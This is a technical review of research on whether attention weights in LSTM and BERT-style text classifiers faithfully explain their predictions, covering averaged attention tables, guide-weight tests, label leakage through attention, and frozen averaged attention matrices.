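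The table can be very useful for describing what a model has learned from a dataset. The top words for negative IMDb reviews were "worst", "awful" and "terrible", but the top two for positive reviews were "8" and "7", because many reviewers include a rating out of ten. For business news, "boston" and "massachusetts" ranked near the top, because many of the articles came from *The Boston Globe*. One heat map with "boston" highlighted could be due to chance, but a high rank across thousands of articles is a good reason to check the data.

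### Does the table predict what the model will do?

To check that these words mattered to the predictions, Shi and colleagues built a second classifier from the table. It takes the five words with the most attention in a text and picks the label with the largest value of

$$\prod_{w \in \text{top five}} \big( I(w, l) + \lambda \big)$$

where $\lambda$ is 1.0 for sentiment and 1.2 for news. They call it a Naive Bayes classifier, after the standard method of multiplying the probabilities of the words in a text. Because the entries in the table are mostly small compared with $\lambda$, the product behaves almost like a sum. In effect, the classifier adds up the importance of five words for each label and picks the largest total.

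They compared its labels with those of a model that puts an attention layer on top of BERT, a pretrained transformer. The Newsroom dataset contains news articles in five categories, and the Beauty dataset contains Amazon reviews of beauty products.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the BERT model | Texts where both classifiers agree | Errors of the BERT model where they agree | Errors of the BERT model where they disagree |
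|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 92.28% | 83.96% | 4.72% | 21.59% |
| IMDb | 92.60% | 86.02% | 5.81% | 17.17% |
| Beauty | 93.72% | 85.45% | 4.56% | 16.30% |

BERT is about three times as likely to be wrong on an IMDb review when its prediction differs from the table's. Shi and colleagues suggest treating such a difference as a warning sign, which seems reasonable.

The same figures also show the limits of using one weight per word. The two classifiers disagree on roughly one IMDb review in seven, where the BERT model gives a different answer from the one its most-attended words would suggest. The BERT model is right in 83% of these disagreements. The second classifier's overall accuracy on IMDb, calculated from the table above, is about 83%, more than nine points below the BERT model's.

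It's tempting to read 86% agreement as evidence that averaged weights can stand in for per-instance attention on most texts. But the five words for each test review are the ones with the most attention in that very review, so the experiment averages the importance of the words and leaves the choice of words to per-instance attention. (When building the table, they also counted only the five most attended words in each training text.)

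The choice of which words to look up can matter a lot. Suppose "great film dull trailer" is a positive review and "great trailer dull film" is a negative one, and the model gives a weight of 0.6 to "great" in the first and to "dull" in the second. In a table built from these two reviews, "great" counts mostly towards positive and "dull" mostly towards negative. A classifier that looks up only the most attended word gets both reviews right. One that looks up all four words finds the same total for each label, so it can't tell the reviews apart. Both classifiers use the same table, but the first also uses the weights computed for each review to choose which word to look up.

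A clean test would have to remove this information. The simplest change is to look up every word in the text, or to pick five words by their average weights, and see how far agreement falls. A comparison with a Naive Bayes classifier that uses only word counts and labels would also help. "Awful" is strong evidence of a negative review whether or not a model attends to it, so this classifier would also agree with the BERT model on many reviews. Only agreement above that level would be evidence about attention.

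Even then, the test would compare two different classifiers. To find out whether the BERT model itself depends on its per-instance weights, an experimenter should keep its word vectors and last layer and replace only the attention weights, using scores fitted on the training texts. The experimenter should then count how many labels change with these weights and how many change with uniform attention.

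### Building a fixed score into the model

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, took a different approach. They kept per-instance attention and multiplied it by a number that depends only on the word:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t \, g_{w_t} \, h_t$$

In the simplest of their three versions, $g_w$ is the sum of the entries in the word's embedding, multiplied by a number learned for that word. Bag-of-words models, which have one weight for each word in the vocabulary, inspired this version. They hoped a fixed score would offset the mixing of information between words in the encoder.

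The experiments covered five datasets, five encoders and two attention formulas. Classification performance stayed about the same. The faithfulness tests deleted words from the input in order of importance. A ranking is better if deleting its top word changes the label more often, and if a smaller share of the words must be deleted to change the label. The table compares models with and without the simplest version of the fixed score.

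| Words ranked by | Attention formula | Labels changed by deleting the top word (without / with) | Share of words deleted before the label changes (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | tanh | 8.4% / 7.3% | 0.44 / 0.39 |
| Attention weight | Dot product | 5.4% / 4.3% | 0.60 / 0.52 |
| Gradient | tanh | 8.2% / 10.2% | 0.36 / 0.21 |
| Gradient | Dot product | 6.9% / 10.9% | 0.42 / 0.22 |
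| Weight × gradient | tanh | 11.7% / 14.0% | 0.32 / 0.17 |
| Weight × gradient | Dot product | 8.2% / 11.8% | 0.41 / 0.21 |

"Gradient" here is the gradient of the predicted class with respect to the attention weight. Rankings that use it improve a lot with the fixed score. When words in hospital records were ranked by weight times gradient, an average of 44 had to be deleted to change the label with the fixed score, compared with 220 without it.

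The attention weights alone, which are what a heat map displays, gain much less, and they get worse at finding the single most important word. A position now contributes $\alpha_t \, g_{w_t} \, (\theta \cdot h_t)$ to the output of a two-class model. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ includes $g_{w_t}$ but the weight itself does not, so the model can store part of a word's importance in the fixed score, where the heat map doesn't show it. The formula also allows $g_w$ to be negative, which would reverse the direction in which a heavily weighted word pushes the prediction.

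Some of the improvement probably comes from the change in the model. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that word omission and two gradient methods that ignore attention also needed fewer deletions in most cases with the fixed score. That suggests the new models depend more on a few individual words, which makes any decent ranking look better. They didn't test the fixed scores with uniform attention, so their results don't show whether the per-instance weights were still needed.

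### When averages rank well but point the wrong way

A similar question arises for other explanation methods, such as SHAP. SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs according to how much each adds compared with a set of background examples. Users can compute SHAP values for a single text or average them over a dataset. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared single-text and averaged values on sentences from film reviews in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026).

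Their inputs were features from a sparse autoencoder rather than words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal vectors, in this case those of GPT-2 Small, as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict sentiment from these features, and computed SHAP values for both. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest SHAP values in that sentence and the 20 with the largest average SHAP values. They switched these features off one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

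The table gives rank correlations between SHAP values and these measured effects. "Importance" considers only the size of the effect, while "direction" takes the sign into account.

| Classifier | Features compared | Importance (single-text / averaged) | Direction (single-text / averaged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.41 / −0.27 | 0.14 / −0.16 |
| Linear | Active in the sentence | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.14 / −0.31 |
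| Neural network | All | 0.35 / −0.22 | 0.10 / −0.24 |
| Neural network | Active in the sentence | 0.08 / 0.37 | 0.09 / −0.44 |

At first, the single-text values look far better at ranking importance. But many features with large averages are zero in a given sentence, and switching off a feature that is already zero does nothing. The averages lost mostly because they included features that weren't there. Among the features active in the sentence, the advantage disappears for the linear classifier and reverses for the neural network. (With a different control, which keeps all the features and adjusts for how active each one is, the single-text values still had a weak correlation with importance, of 0.18 and 0.15.)

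The single-text values kept their advantage in direction under the control, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about which way a feature pushes the classifier in a particular sentence. The single-text values also indicate direction poorly, with correlations of at most 0.14. Most of their advantage comes from the averages being systematically wrong.

The way they averaged the SHAP values may explain part of that. For the linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its activity in the sentence and its mean activity in 100 background sentences. They averaged these signed values over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset, so the differences above and below the mean nearly cancel, and the sign of what remains depends heavily on which 100 sentences served as the background. The classifier's plain coefficients don't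 have this problem. In a separate test over the whole dataset, their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41, compared with −0.05 for the averaged SHAP values.

Attention weights are never negative, so averaging them can't cause this kind of cancellation. A list of average weights also applies only to words in the text, which corresponds to comparing only active features. Losing direction matters more for the polarities that a heat map leaves out. In an LSTM classifier, "great" can push the prediction towards positive in one review and towards negative after "not" in another. A list that gives "great" one average polarity would get the second review wrong even if it ranked the importance of every word correctly.

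## Each text's weights frozen into a simpler model

Averaging attention weights removes their dependence on the particular text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with guide weights instead keeps each text's weights and removes context from the rest of the model.

### How the test works

They first trained the ordinary LSTM classifier on a task and recorded its attention weights for each text. They then built a second classifier with neither an LSTM nor an attention layer. It has a single hidden layer that turns each word's embedding into a vector without using the words around it. They call this network an MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron. In both training and testing, it multiplies each vector by the weight the LSTM gave that position, and adds up the results:

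$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} \alpha_t^{\text{guide}} \, p_{w_t}\Big), \qquad p_w = \theta \cdot \tanh(U e_w + d)$$

The MLP learns $U$, $d$ and $\theta$ from the labels. Training can therefore change a word's polarity $p_w$, but not the guide weights.

The MLP gives each word one polarity, so context can affect its output only through the guide weights. With suitable guide weights, it can still distinguish the toy reviews "great film dull trailer" and "great trailer dull film", which a classifier using only fixed word scores can't do.

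Wiegreffe and Pinter call the simpler classifier a "Bag of Words model" in their code, the usual term for classifiers that ignore word order. The name is accurate when the weights are uniform or the MLP learns its own, but less accurate when the guide weights come from an LSTM, since reordering the words can change those weights.

"Attention is not not Explanation" compared four sets of weights: uniform weights, weights the MLP learned itself, the LSTM's weights, and the weights of an adversary trained to copy the LSTM's predictions while using different attention weights.

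Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the MLP that learns its own weights is the same as the setup Jain and Wallace call "average". The name refers to the weighted average of word vectors that the model's learned attention layer computes, not to attention weights averaged over texts. The "average" columns in Jain and Wallace's results show what happens without a contextual encoder, and are not evidence about replacing per-instance attention with averages.

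### The scores

The table gives F1 on the positive class. The last two rows repeat the scores of the full LSTM classifier for comparison.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP, taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
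| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |

Leaving aside the adversary's weights, the MLP did best on every task with the LSTM's weights, worse with its own, and worst with uniform ones. With the LSTM's weights, it scored within 0.022 of the full LSTM classifier on Diabetes, within 0.007 on Anemia and SST, and slightly higher on IMDb. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

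The result also helps to resolve an ambiguity in heat maps. A weight in the LSTM applies to a hidden state that mixes a word with its context, while the same weight in the MLP applies to the word alone. If the LSTM's large weights had mostly fallen on words that mattered only because of their neighbours, they would have guided the MLP poorly. Their success suggests that they usually fall on words that are informative in themselves, which supports displaying them over the text.

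The score with uniform weights on Diabetes may be very low because the MLP keeps the signal from a telltale word at one position. The tanh function keeps every number in that position's vector between −1 and 1, so the word has little effect on an average over 1,858 words. An LSTM can pass the signal to many other positions, so some of it remains after averaging.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that the MLP with the LSTM's weights beats the LSTM with uniform weights on all four tasks. They take this as a sign that the attention module matters more than the "word-level architecture", meaning whether the model has an LSTM or an MLP below it. But that MLP still benefits from context, because an LSTM computed its weights. An MLP that learns its own weights, without context, does about as well here as the uniform LSTM, beating it on Anemia and IMDb and losing to it on Diabetes and SST.

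Later accounts have overstated the strength of this result. For example, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, write that the LSTM's weights gave "significantly better performance" than the MLP's own, but Wiegreffe and Pinter report no significance test and give only one score per setting.

### How much the individual text adds

The MLP that learns its own attention gives each word a fixed score, while the LSTM's scores also depend on the neighbouring words. The F1 difference between the MLP with its own weights and the MLP with the LSTM's weights is therefore the closest published measure of what per-instance attention adds to fixed word scores in these classifiers, though Wiegreffe and Pinter designed the experiment for a different purpose.

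| Task | Gain from uniform weights to the MLP's own | Further gain with the LSTM's weights | Share of the total gain that the fixed list achieves | Errors avoided by the further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.295 | 0.054 | 85% | about 34 of 1,614 texts |
| Anemia | 0.047 | 0.011 | 81% | about 18 of 1,262 |
| SST | 0.005 | 0.007 | 42% | about 12 of 1,725 |
| IMDb | 0.025 | 0.017 | 60% | about 74 of 4,356 |

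The last column assumes that each classifier's precision and recall are equal, which makes it possible to convert F1 into a number of errors.

On the hospital records, a fixed list provides more than four fifths of the benefit of attention. That makes sense if a handful of words identify the positive cases, since those words should score highly in any record. On the reviews, the list's share is smaller, but so is the total benefit of attention. The gain from replacing uniform weights with the LSTM's is 0.012 on SST and 0.042 on IMDb.

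Without error bars, it's hard to know which of the further gains are real. Wiegreffe and Pinter's copies of the base model again give a rough idea of the noise. Among the five with the least pressure to change their attention, F1 varied by 0.012 on Diabetes and SST, 0.006 on Anemia and 0.002 on IMDb. By that standard, the further gains on Diabetes and IMDb look real, the one on Anemia is less certain, and the one on SST, which amounts to about a dozen sentences, could easily be chance. Separately trained MLPs may vary more than copies of one LSTM, however. All four datasets show a gain, but that would happen by chance one time in sixteen if there were no real differences.

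Even a real gain may not come from tailoring the weights to each text, because the LSTM may have learned a better general score for each word. Training changes a word's attention score in proportion to its attention weight, which starts out tiny in a long record, so an MLP may have trouble finding the few words that deserve a high score. An LSTM spreads the signal from these words over many positions, which could make them easier to find. Its weights could then help the MLP even if the LSTM gave each word practically the same score in every record.

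Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't test a word-averaged guide, which would separate these two explanations. An experimenter could fit one score per word to the LSTM's weights, then train the MLP with weights based on those scores. If the MLP's F1 on Diabetes were near 0.753, the LSTM's advantage would come from the per-word scores, and if it stayed near 0.699, from weights that depend on the particular record. The experiment shouldn't be difficult, since the published code already has a script for imposing another model's weights on the MLP.

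Such a guide would also show whether context in the attention matters more on some tasks than on others. Jain and Wallace found that models without a contextual encoder performed about as well as LSTMs at classification but much worse at answering questions. A small gain over a fixed list on these four tasks therefore may not hold for other kinds of task.

### The adversary's weights as guides

Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the test to judge their adversaries. They argue that if an adversary's weights are a true alternative to the base model's, both sets should guide the simpler model equally well.

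On three of the four tasks they clearly weren't. The table compares how well each adversary classified texts with how well the MLP did using that adversary's weights.

| Task | JSD between adversary and base model | F1 of the adversary | F1 of the MLP with its weights | F1 of the MLP with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.503 | 0.404 |
| Anemia | 0.576 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.873 |
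| SST | 0.623 | 0.815 | 0.592 | 0.812 |
| IMDb | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.863 |

On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights were much worse than no attention. The SST score of 0.592 is below the 0.67 that a classifier gets by labelling every sentence positive, and not far above the 0.5 expected from coin flips.

On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this an outlier. Their explanation is that most of the records are positive, and positive records tend to contain a handful of indicative words, which makes the base model's weights hard to replace. As a result, the Anemia adversary ended up closer to the base model, with a JSD of 0.576, compared with more than 0.61 on the other tasks.

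That difference may be enough, even though it looks small. If an adversary moved most of the weight to words that had none, a JSD of 0.576 would mean that it left about 6% of the weight where it was. In an Anemia record of average length, 6% is around 130 times what uniform attention gives a single word, so a few informative words could still stand out. On SST, the corresponding remainder is about 3%, while uniform attention gives each word in an average sentence about 5%, so the adversary there leaves the informative words with less weight than uniform attention does.

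On Anemia, two quite different sets of weights guided the simpler model equally well, so by Wiegreffe and Pinter's criterion the adversary's weights are a true alternative there. Their general claim that adversarial weights do badly in this test holds for three of the four tasks.

The failures on the other tasks can also be interpreted in more than one way, because the adversary's own LSTM can move information between positions. In Amini and Kosseim's artificial reviews, an adversary could classify texts well with its attention on the word "something". An MLP would get nothing from such weights, since the word itself carries no sentiment. The weights would fail to guide the MLP even though they correctly showed which hidden states the adversary used. The failures do show that the adversary's heat maps are misleading when read as maps of words.

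### Useful to one model, but an explanation of another?

The test's main weakness is that it measures the MLP's performance, while the heat map is supposed to explain the LSTM. If people underlined the sentiment words in every review and an experimenter turned the underlining into guide weights, the MLP would probably do very well. Yet those weights would contain no information about how any LSTM reached its predictions.

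The base model's attention weights may not have influenced its predictions. If an LSTM gave every hidden state in a review the same polarity, its attention weights would have no effect on the output. They could still guide an MLP well if the attention layer had learned to favour "great" and "dull" early in training, before the LSTM spread that information across the hidden states. Replacing the weights in the trained LSTM itself would reveal this problem, which the guide test would not detect.

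A poster by Wiegreffe and Pinter presents the test as one of several conditions. If attention is a faithful explanation, the weights should work well in a model without context. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, and the adversary with its attention on "something" suggests that an explanation can fail without being unfaithful, at least if it is an explanation in terms of hidden states.

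The conclusion is also in some tension with the purpose of a heat map. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that the importance they found is "not model-dependent". That makes the weights more informative about the task, since a different classifier can use them too. But a heat map is meant to explain one particular model, including any flaws that other models don't share.

Their claim is narrower than their paper's title might suggest. In the poster, they recommend guide weights for judging "token-output correlation", or how words relate to labels. In the paper, they say that good performance fulfils "a certain sense of explainability", and conclude that trained attention learns something meaningful about the relationship between words and predictions. They also say that anyone looking for the one true, faithful account of a model's reasoning should be wary because adversaries exist.

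The MLP did better with the frozen weights than with uniform weights on all four tasks, which is good evidence for the narrow claim that the weights are not arbitrary. But the F1 scores are computed over whole datasets, so they don't show whether the weights on any particular review highlight the words behind its label, or even whether the MLP and the LSTM give that review the same label.

### Weights that carry the label

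A set of weights can help a second model without pointing at evidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a system that picks out a full stop whenever its prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. A second classifier can recover the label perfectly from the punctuation mark, although neither mark expresses sentiment.

The same thing could happen with guide weights. Suppose every review contains one comma and one full stop, and an LSTM gives 0.9 of the weight to the full stop in positive reviews and to the comma in negative ones. An MLP trained with these weights can learn a polarity of +2 for the full stop and −2 for the comma. If the remaining weight falls on words with zero polarity, its outputs are +1.8 and −1.8, and it classifies every review correctly. A model with fixed word scores can't do this, because it would give the two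 marks the same relative weights in every review.

Leakage of this kind would therefore inflate the gap that seems to measure per-instance attention. The weights would depend on the individual text, but they would reflect the LSTM's prediction rather than show what led to it.

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. Their extreme example is a model that highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. They acknowledge that information about position is lost when a model only adds up the weighted vectors, as the classifiers here do. But different words tend to occur at the start and end of a text, so the highlighted word could still partly indicate the label.

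They trace the problem to the way attention models learn. To measure how informative a word is, one would ideally pair texts with weights at random, as in a randomised trial. In ordinary training, the attention layer computes the weights from the text, so the later layers receive only pairs in which the weights already depend on the content. They compare this to judging the health effects of uranium mining from the lifespans of miners, who tend to be stronger than average to begin with.

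To show that models take such shortcuts, Bai and colleagues added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDb review and trained classifiers on the results. The attention layer could use the whole review to compute its weights, but could place them only on the first five words and the four added tokens. They kept the word embeddings fixed. Putting weight on the added tokens would not help a model highlight evidence.

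| Reviews | Weight on "A" | Weight on "B", "C" and "D" | Total on meaningless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68.0% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Negative | 0.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |

These are averages over ten runs of the version that adds up the weighted vectors, measured on the training reviews. The choice of token predicts the label almost perfectly. The same token signalled "positive" across runs, probably because the fixed embedding of "A" happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are closer to "bad".

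In another experiment, Bai and colleagues used L2X, a method that trains one network to select a few words and another to predict a classifier's output from them. They gave the selecting network the classifier's prediction as an extra input, then ran the original classifier on only the ten selected words of each IMDb review. Adding the extra input reduced how often the classifier reproduced its own predictions from 89.2% to 48.8%, about the same as guessing. The selection now often consisted of words like "and", which the second network could have learned to treat as a code but which carried little information for the original classifier.

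In an experiment with images, a single pixel was enough to carry a code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, used L2X to select one pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, and the second network identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. They also trained an evaluator on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden, so that it could learn what the pixels show but not what their selection means. Given the same single pixels, it was 11.4% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues warn that retraining a model on the selected inputs lets it learn the code. The guide test is similar, because it trains the MLP with the LSTM's weights in place.

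The problem is common among methods that highlight different inputs for each instance. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive the exact conditions under which the choice of inputs leaks no information about the label or the unselected inputs, and show that existing methods don't meet them.

### Did the LSTM's weights leak?

Nobody has tested Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide weights for leakage, but there are reasons to think any leakage wasn't severe. In the experiment with the meaningless tokens, the model could use most of the review only through the attention weights, so training rewarded it for encoding the label in them. An ordinary LSTM classifier can carry the label in its hidden states, so training puts little pressure on it to encode the label in the weights.

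On IMDb, the adversary's LSTM processed the whole review and reached an F1 of 0.905, but its attention weights brought the MLP only to 0.700. So an LSTM's weights don't necessarily reveal the label in a form that an MLP can learn. Leakage could still occur in the base model, which was trained differently, or on Anemia, where the MLP did surprisingly well with the adversary's weights.

If the LSTM's weights would otherwise be at least as good as the MLP's own, leakage can account for no more than the further gain of 0.007 to 0.054 from switching to the LSTM's weights. The much larger gain on Diabetes, from uniform weights to the MLP's own, came from fixed scores, which can't signal a label in this way.

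A method from Bai and colleagues could make the test safer. They first train the later layers of a model with random attention weights, then freeze those layers and train only the attention layer. In the version that adds up the weighted vectors, this cut the weight on the meaningless tokens from 68.3% to 6.9% in positive reviews and from 93.5% to 20.6% in negative ones. For the guide test, an experimenter could train the MLP with random attention weights and impose the LSTM's weights only afterwards, so that the MLP could not learn that a heavily weighted comma means "negative".

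This wouldn't catch every leak. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, say that an explanation is "encoding" if the fact that it selected certain words helps to predict the label, even for someone who already knows what those words are. In symbols, with $y$ for the label, $x_v = a$ for the selected words and $E_v$ for whether the explanation selected them, an explanation encodes if

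$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

for some selections that actually occur. The definition is for explanations that show some words and hide the rest, so applying it to a heat map means counting only the most heavily shaded words as selected.

Puli and colleagues illustrate the problem with three fair coins. If coin $c$ shows heads, the label matches coin $a$ 90% of the time, and otherwise it matches coin $b$ 90% of the time. An explanation could show $a$ when $c$ is heads and $b$ when it is tails. Coin $a$ alone matches the label only 70% of the time, but the coin shown in the explanation matches it 90% of the time, because the choice of coin depends on $c$, which the explanation never shows. They prove that the kind of evaluator used for the digits, which never learns the code, still scores this explanation above one that always shows $c$.

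Useful per-instance attention can work the same way. In "great film dull trailer", "film" makes the model put its weight on "great", just as $c$ determines which coin matters. This is a legitimate use of context, and it can help the MLP classify the review correctly. But someone who sees only "great" highlighted can't tell that the prediction also depended on "film".

A leak can also look convincing. Puli and colleagues describe a review that says "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explanation could use "not great" to work out that the review is negative and then highlight "terrible". Because "terrible" usually does indicate a bad review, even an MLP trained with random weights would give it a negative polarity and label the review correctly. But "terrible" describes the reviewer's day, and "not great", which gives the opinion of the film, is not highlighted.

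## Averaged attention matrices in transformer classifiers

The LSTM classifiers have one attention layer, so each text gets a single set of weights. Transformers use attention throughout the network. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes weights between all pairs of tokens.

### A matrix for every head

Each head turns a token's current vector into three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of one token's query and the other token's key. For a text of $n$ tokens, applying softmax to each query's scores gives a matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns:

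$$A^h = \text{softmax}\big(Q^h (K^h)^\top\big)$$

Row $i$ of a head's attention matrix contains token $i$'s weights on all the tokens in the text, including itself. The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, weighted by that row. The layer combines the outputs of its heads, and the next layer repeats the process on the resulting vectors.

For a 20-token review, BERT's 144 heads compute 57,600 weights, so anyone who wants one number per word has to choose a head and a row or average the weights in some way. An obvious choice is the last layer's row for the start token, a special token placed before each text. BERT uses this token's final vector for its prediction. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, examined these weights in fine-tuned models, which are pretrained networks trained further on a labelled task. On four of their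 seven tasks, including sentiment classification on SST-2 (a larger version of SST), the largest weight was on the separator, a special token marking the end of a sentence. On the other three, the largest weights were on punctuation. A heat map of these weights would mostly highlight tokens that mean nothing to a reader.

### Freezing every head at its average

In 2022, Hassid and colleagues measured how much pretrained transformers depend on computing new weights for each text. Their method is called PAPA (Probing Analysis for PLMs' Attention, where PLMs are pretrained language models). It runs a model over a collection $D$ of unlabelled texts and averages each head's matrices entry by entry:

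$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

The head then uses $C^h$ for every text, with the rows rescaled to fit the text's actual length.

An averaged attention matrix is useful only if a given position contains something comparable in different texts. The separator normally comes right after the last word, so its position depends on the length of the text. Hassid and colleagues moved it to the end of the padded input, and for tasks with two sentences they put another separator in the middle. Attention to the separator then became attention to a fixed position, which the average can preserve.

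The small classifier on top of the unchanged network combines the token vectors from every layer without using attention. One classifier was trained with the network's original attention and another with the frozen matrices, and their scores were compared.

To freeze only some of the heads, they first had to rank them. They temporarily gave each head a mixture of its computed and averaged weights:

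$$B_i^h = \lambda^h A_i^h + (1 - \lambda^h)\, C^h$$

The number $\lambda^h$ starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it along with the small classifier. A low final value suggests the average works well enough for that head. Hassid and colleagues froze the heads with the lowest values, removed the mixing and trained a new classifier. On MNLI (MultiNLI), choosing heads this way worked better than choosing them at random or layer by layer.

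### What was left after averaging

The experiments covered six tasks and two sizes each of BERT and two later models of the same kind, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Freezing every head lowered scores by an average of 8%. Freezing half the heads usually made little difference and sometimes raised scores.

The table shows the results for the smaller RoBERTa. In the "no attention" column, every attention matrix is all zeros, so no information passes between tokens until the small classifier combines them. The last column gives the share of the original model's gain over "no attention" that remains with averaged matrices.

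| Task | Original | Averaged | No attention | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

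The scores are accuracies for SST-2 and MNLI, a correlation for CoLA (0 for guessing), and F1 for the rest.

An 8% drop is more significant than it sounds, because removing attention altogether lowers this model's scores by only about 26% on average. The word vectors and the small classifier can perform much of the task without it. Averaging lowers the scores by about 9%, roughly a third as much. Hassid and colleagues also write that no drop was greater than 20%, but this can't be true of single tasks, since the CoLA score falls by 34%, from 0.47 to 0.31.

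Averaged matrices work very well for identifying names and parts of speech, where the neighbouring words provide much of the evidence. They work worst on MNLI, where the model has to compare two sentences. The MRPC result is also weaker than it looks, because labelling every pair a paraphrase already gives an F1 of about 0.81. Averaging removes most of the model's small advantage over that baseline.

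The percentages in the last column are rough, because the scores have only two decimals and the frozen matrices give later layers unfamiliar inputs. When Hassid and colleagues trained the averaged matrices on the task's labels, the MNLI score rose from 0.69 to 0.72, while the SST-2 score stayed at 0.87. They describe their results as a lower bound on what a model with fixed attention could achieve.

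### Positions without words

Other fixed matrices did much worse on SST-2 than the averaged ones, which reached an accuracy of 0.87. An identity matrix, where each token attends only to itself, scored 0.80, and a distance-based matrix, where the weight falls in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, scored 0.79. Both scores are about the same as with no attention. The advantage of the averaged matrices therefore comes from something more specific than a general preference for nearby words.

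The accuracy of the averaged matrices doesn't come from the vocabulary of film reviews, however. Hassid and colleagues replaced the SST-2 averages with averages computed on MNLI, and accuracy was still 0.87. On the four other tasks they tried, the switch changed the scores by at most 0.01. Averages from MNLI, a dataset about inference between sentences, could hardly encode a list of important sentiment words.

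In about 90% of the averaged matrices, tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of the matrices put most of their weight on the start token or separators. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) had already reported heads with these patterns in BERT, along with others that follow grammar, such as heads that link verbs to their direct objects.

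For some heads, the average is even simpler than a full matrix. Li and colleagues, who froze heads partway through training a language model, replaced each head's average with a formula:

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\big(\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j}\big)$$

where token $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The head needs one number $\alpha_j$ for each position and one number $\rho_{i-j}$ for each distance. Using this formula instead of the full averages changed the trained model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by less than 0.014%. The frozen heads therefore needed no information about particular words.

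Sentiment can survive averaging, as a small example shows. Suppose a head links "great" to "not" when the two words are adjacent. In "not great film", the attention weights from "great" to the three words are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and in "truly great film" they are 0.1, 0.9 and 0. Averaging by position gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so in both texts "great" takes half its information from the preceding word. Because the value vectors come from the actual text, "great" still receives information from "not", but less than before. If the negation were four words earlier, as in "not by any stretch great", an average that mainly covers neighbours would probably miss it.

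### Stronger models and fine-tuned models

When Hassid and colleagues froze every attention head, the scores of models that had started out better fell more. Accuracy for the larger RoBERTa fell from 0.93 to 0.85 on SST-2 and from 0.81 to 0.68 on MNLI. It had been better than the smaller RoBERTa on both tasks, but did slightly worse on both with frozen attention. Hassid and colleagues suggest that stronger models do better partly because they use attention more.

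That may be right, but the larger models also have 24 layers and 384 heads. Freezing attention in all of them changes more of the network, and errors can build up from layer to layer. A comparison of six models can't separate these explanations.

PAPA also leaves the pretrained network unchanged, while most people who use BERT as a classifier fine-tune it. Kovaleva and colleagues compared attention before and after fine-tuning and found that the last two layers changed the most on all but one task. Attention weights that depend on the task, and perhaps on the individual text, could therefore matter more in a fine-tuned classifier than PAPA's results suggest.

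Kovaleva and colleagues gave single heads of fine-tuned BERT models uniform attention and found that on every task, some of these changes improved the score, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Making a whole layer uniform raised accuracy by as much as 3.2 points on RTE, a task about inference between sentences. However, some gains are expected by chance when picking the best of 144 heads, and 3.2 points on RTE is only about nine of the 277 validation examples. The experiment shows that many individual heads are dispensable, but it is weak evidence that they do harm.

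Li and colleagues froze a quarter of the heads of a fine-tuned small language model at their average attention weights, without training the model further. Accuracy fell by about one point on both SST-2 and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. This is closer to what the owner of a fine-tuned classifier would want to know, but it covers only the heads whose weights varied least between texts.

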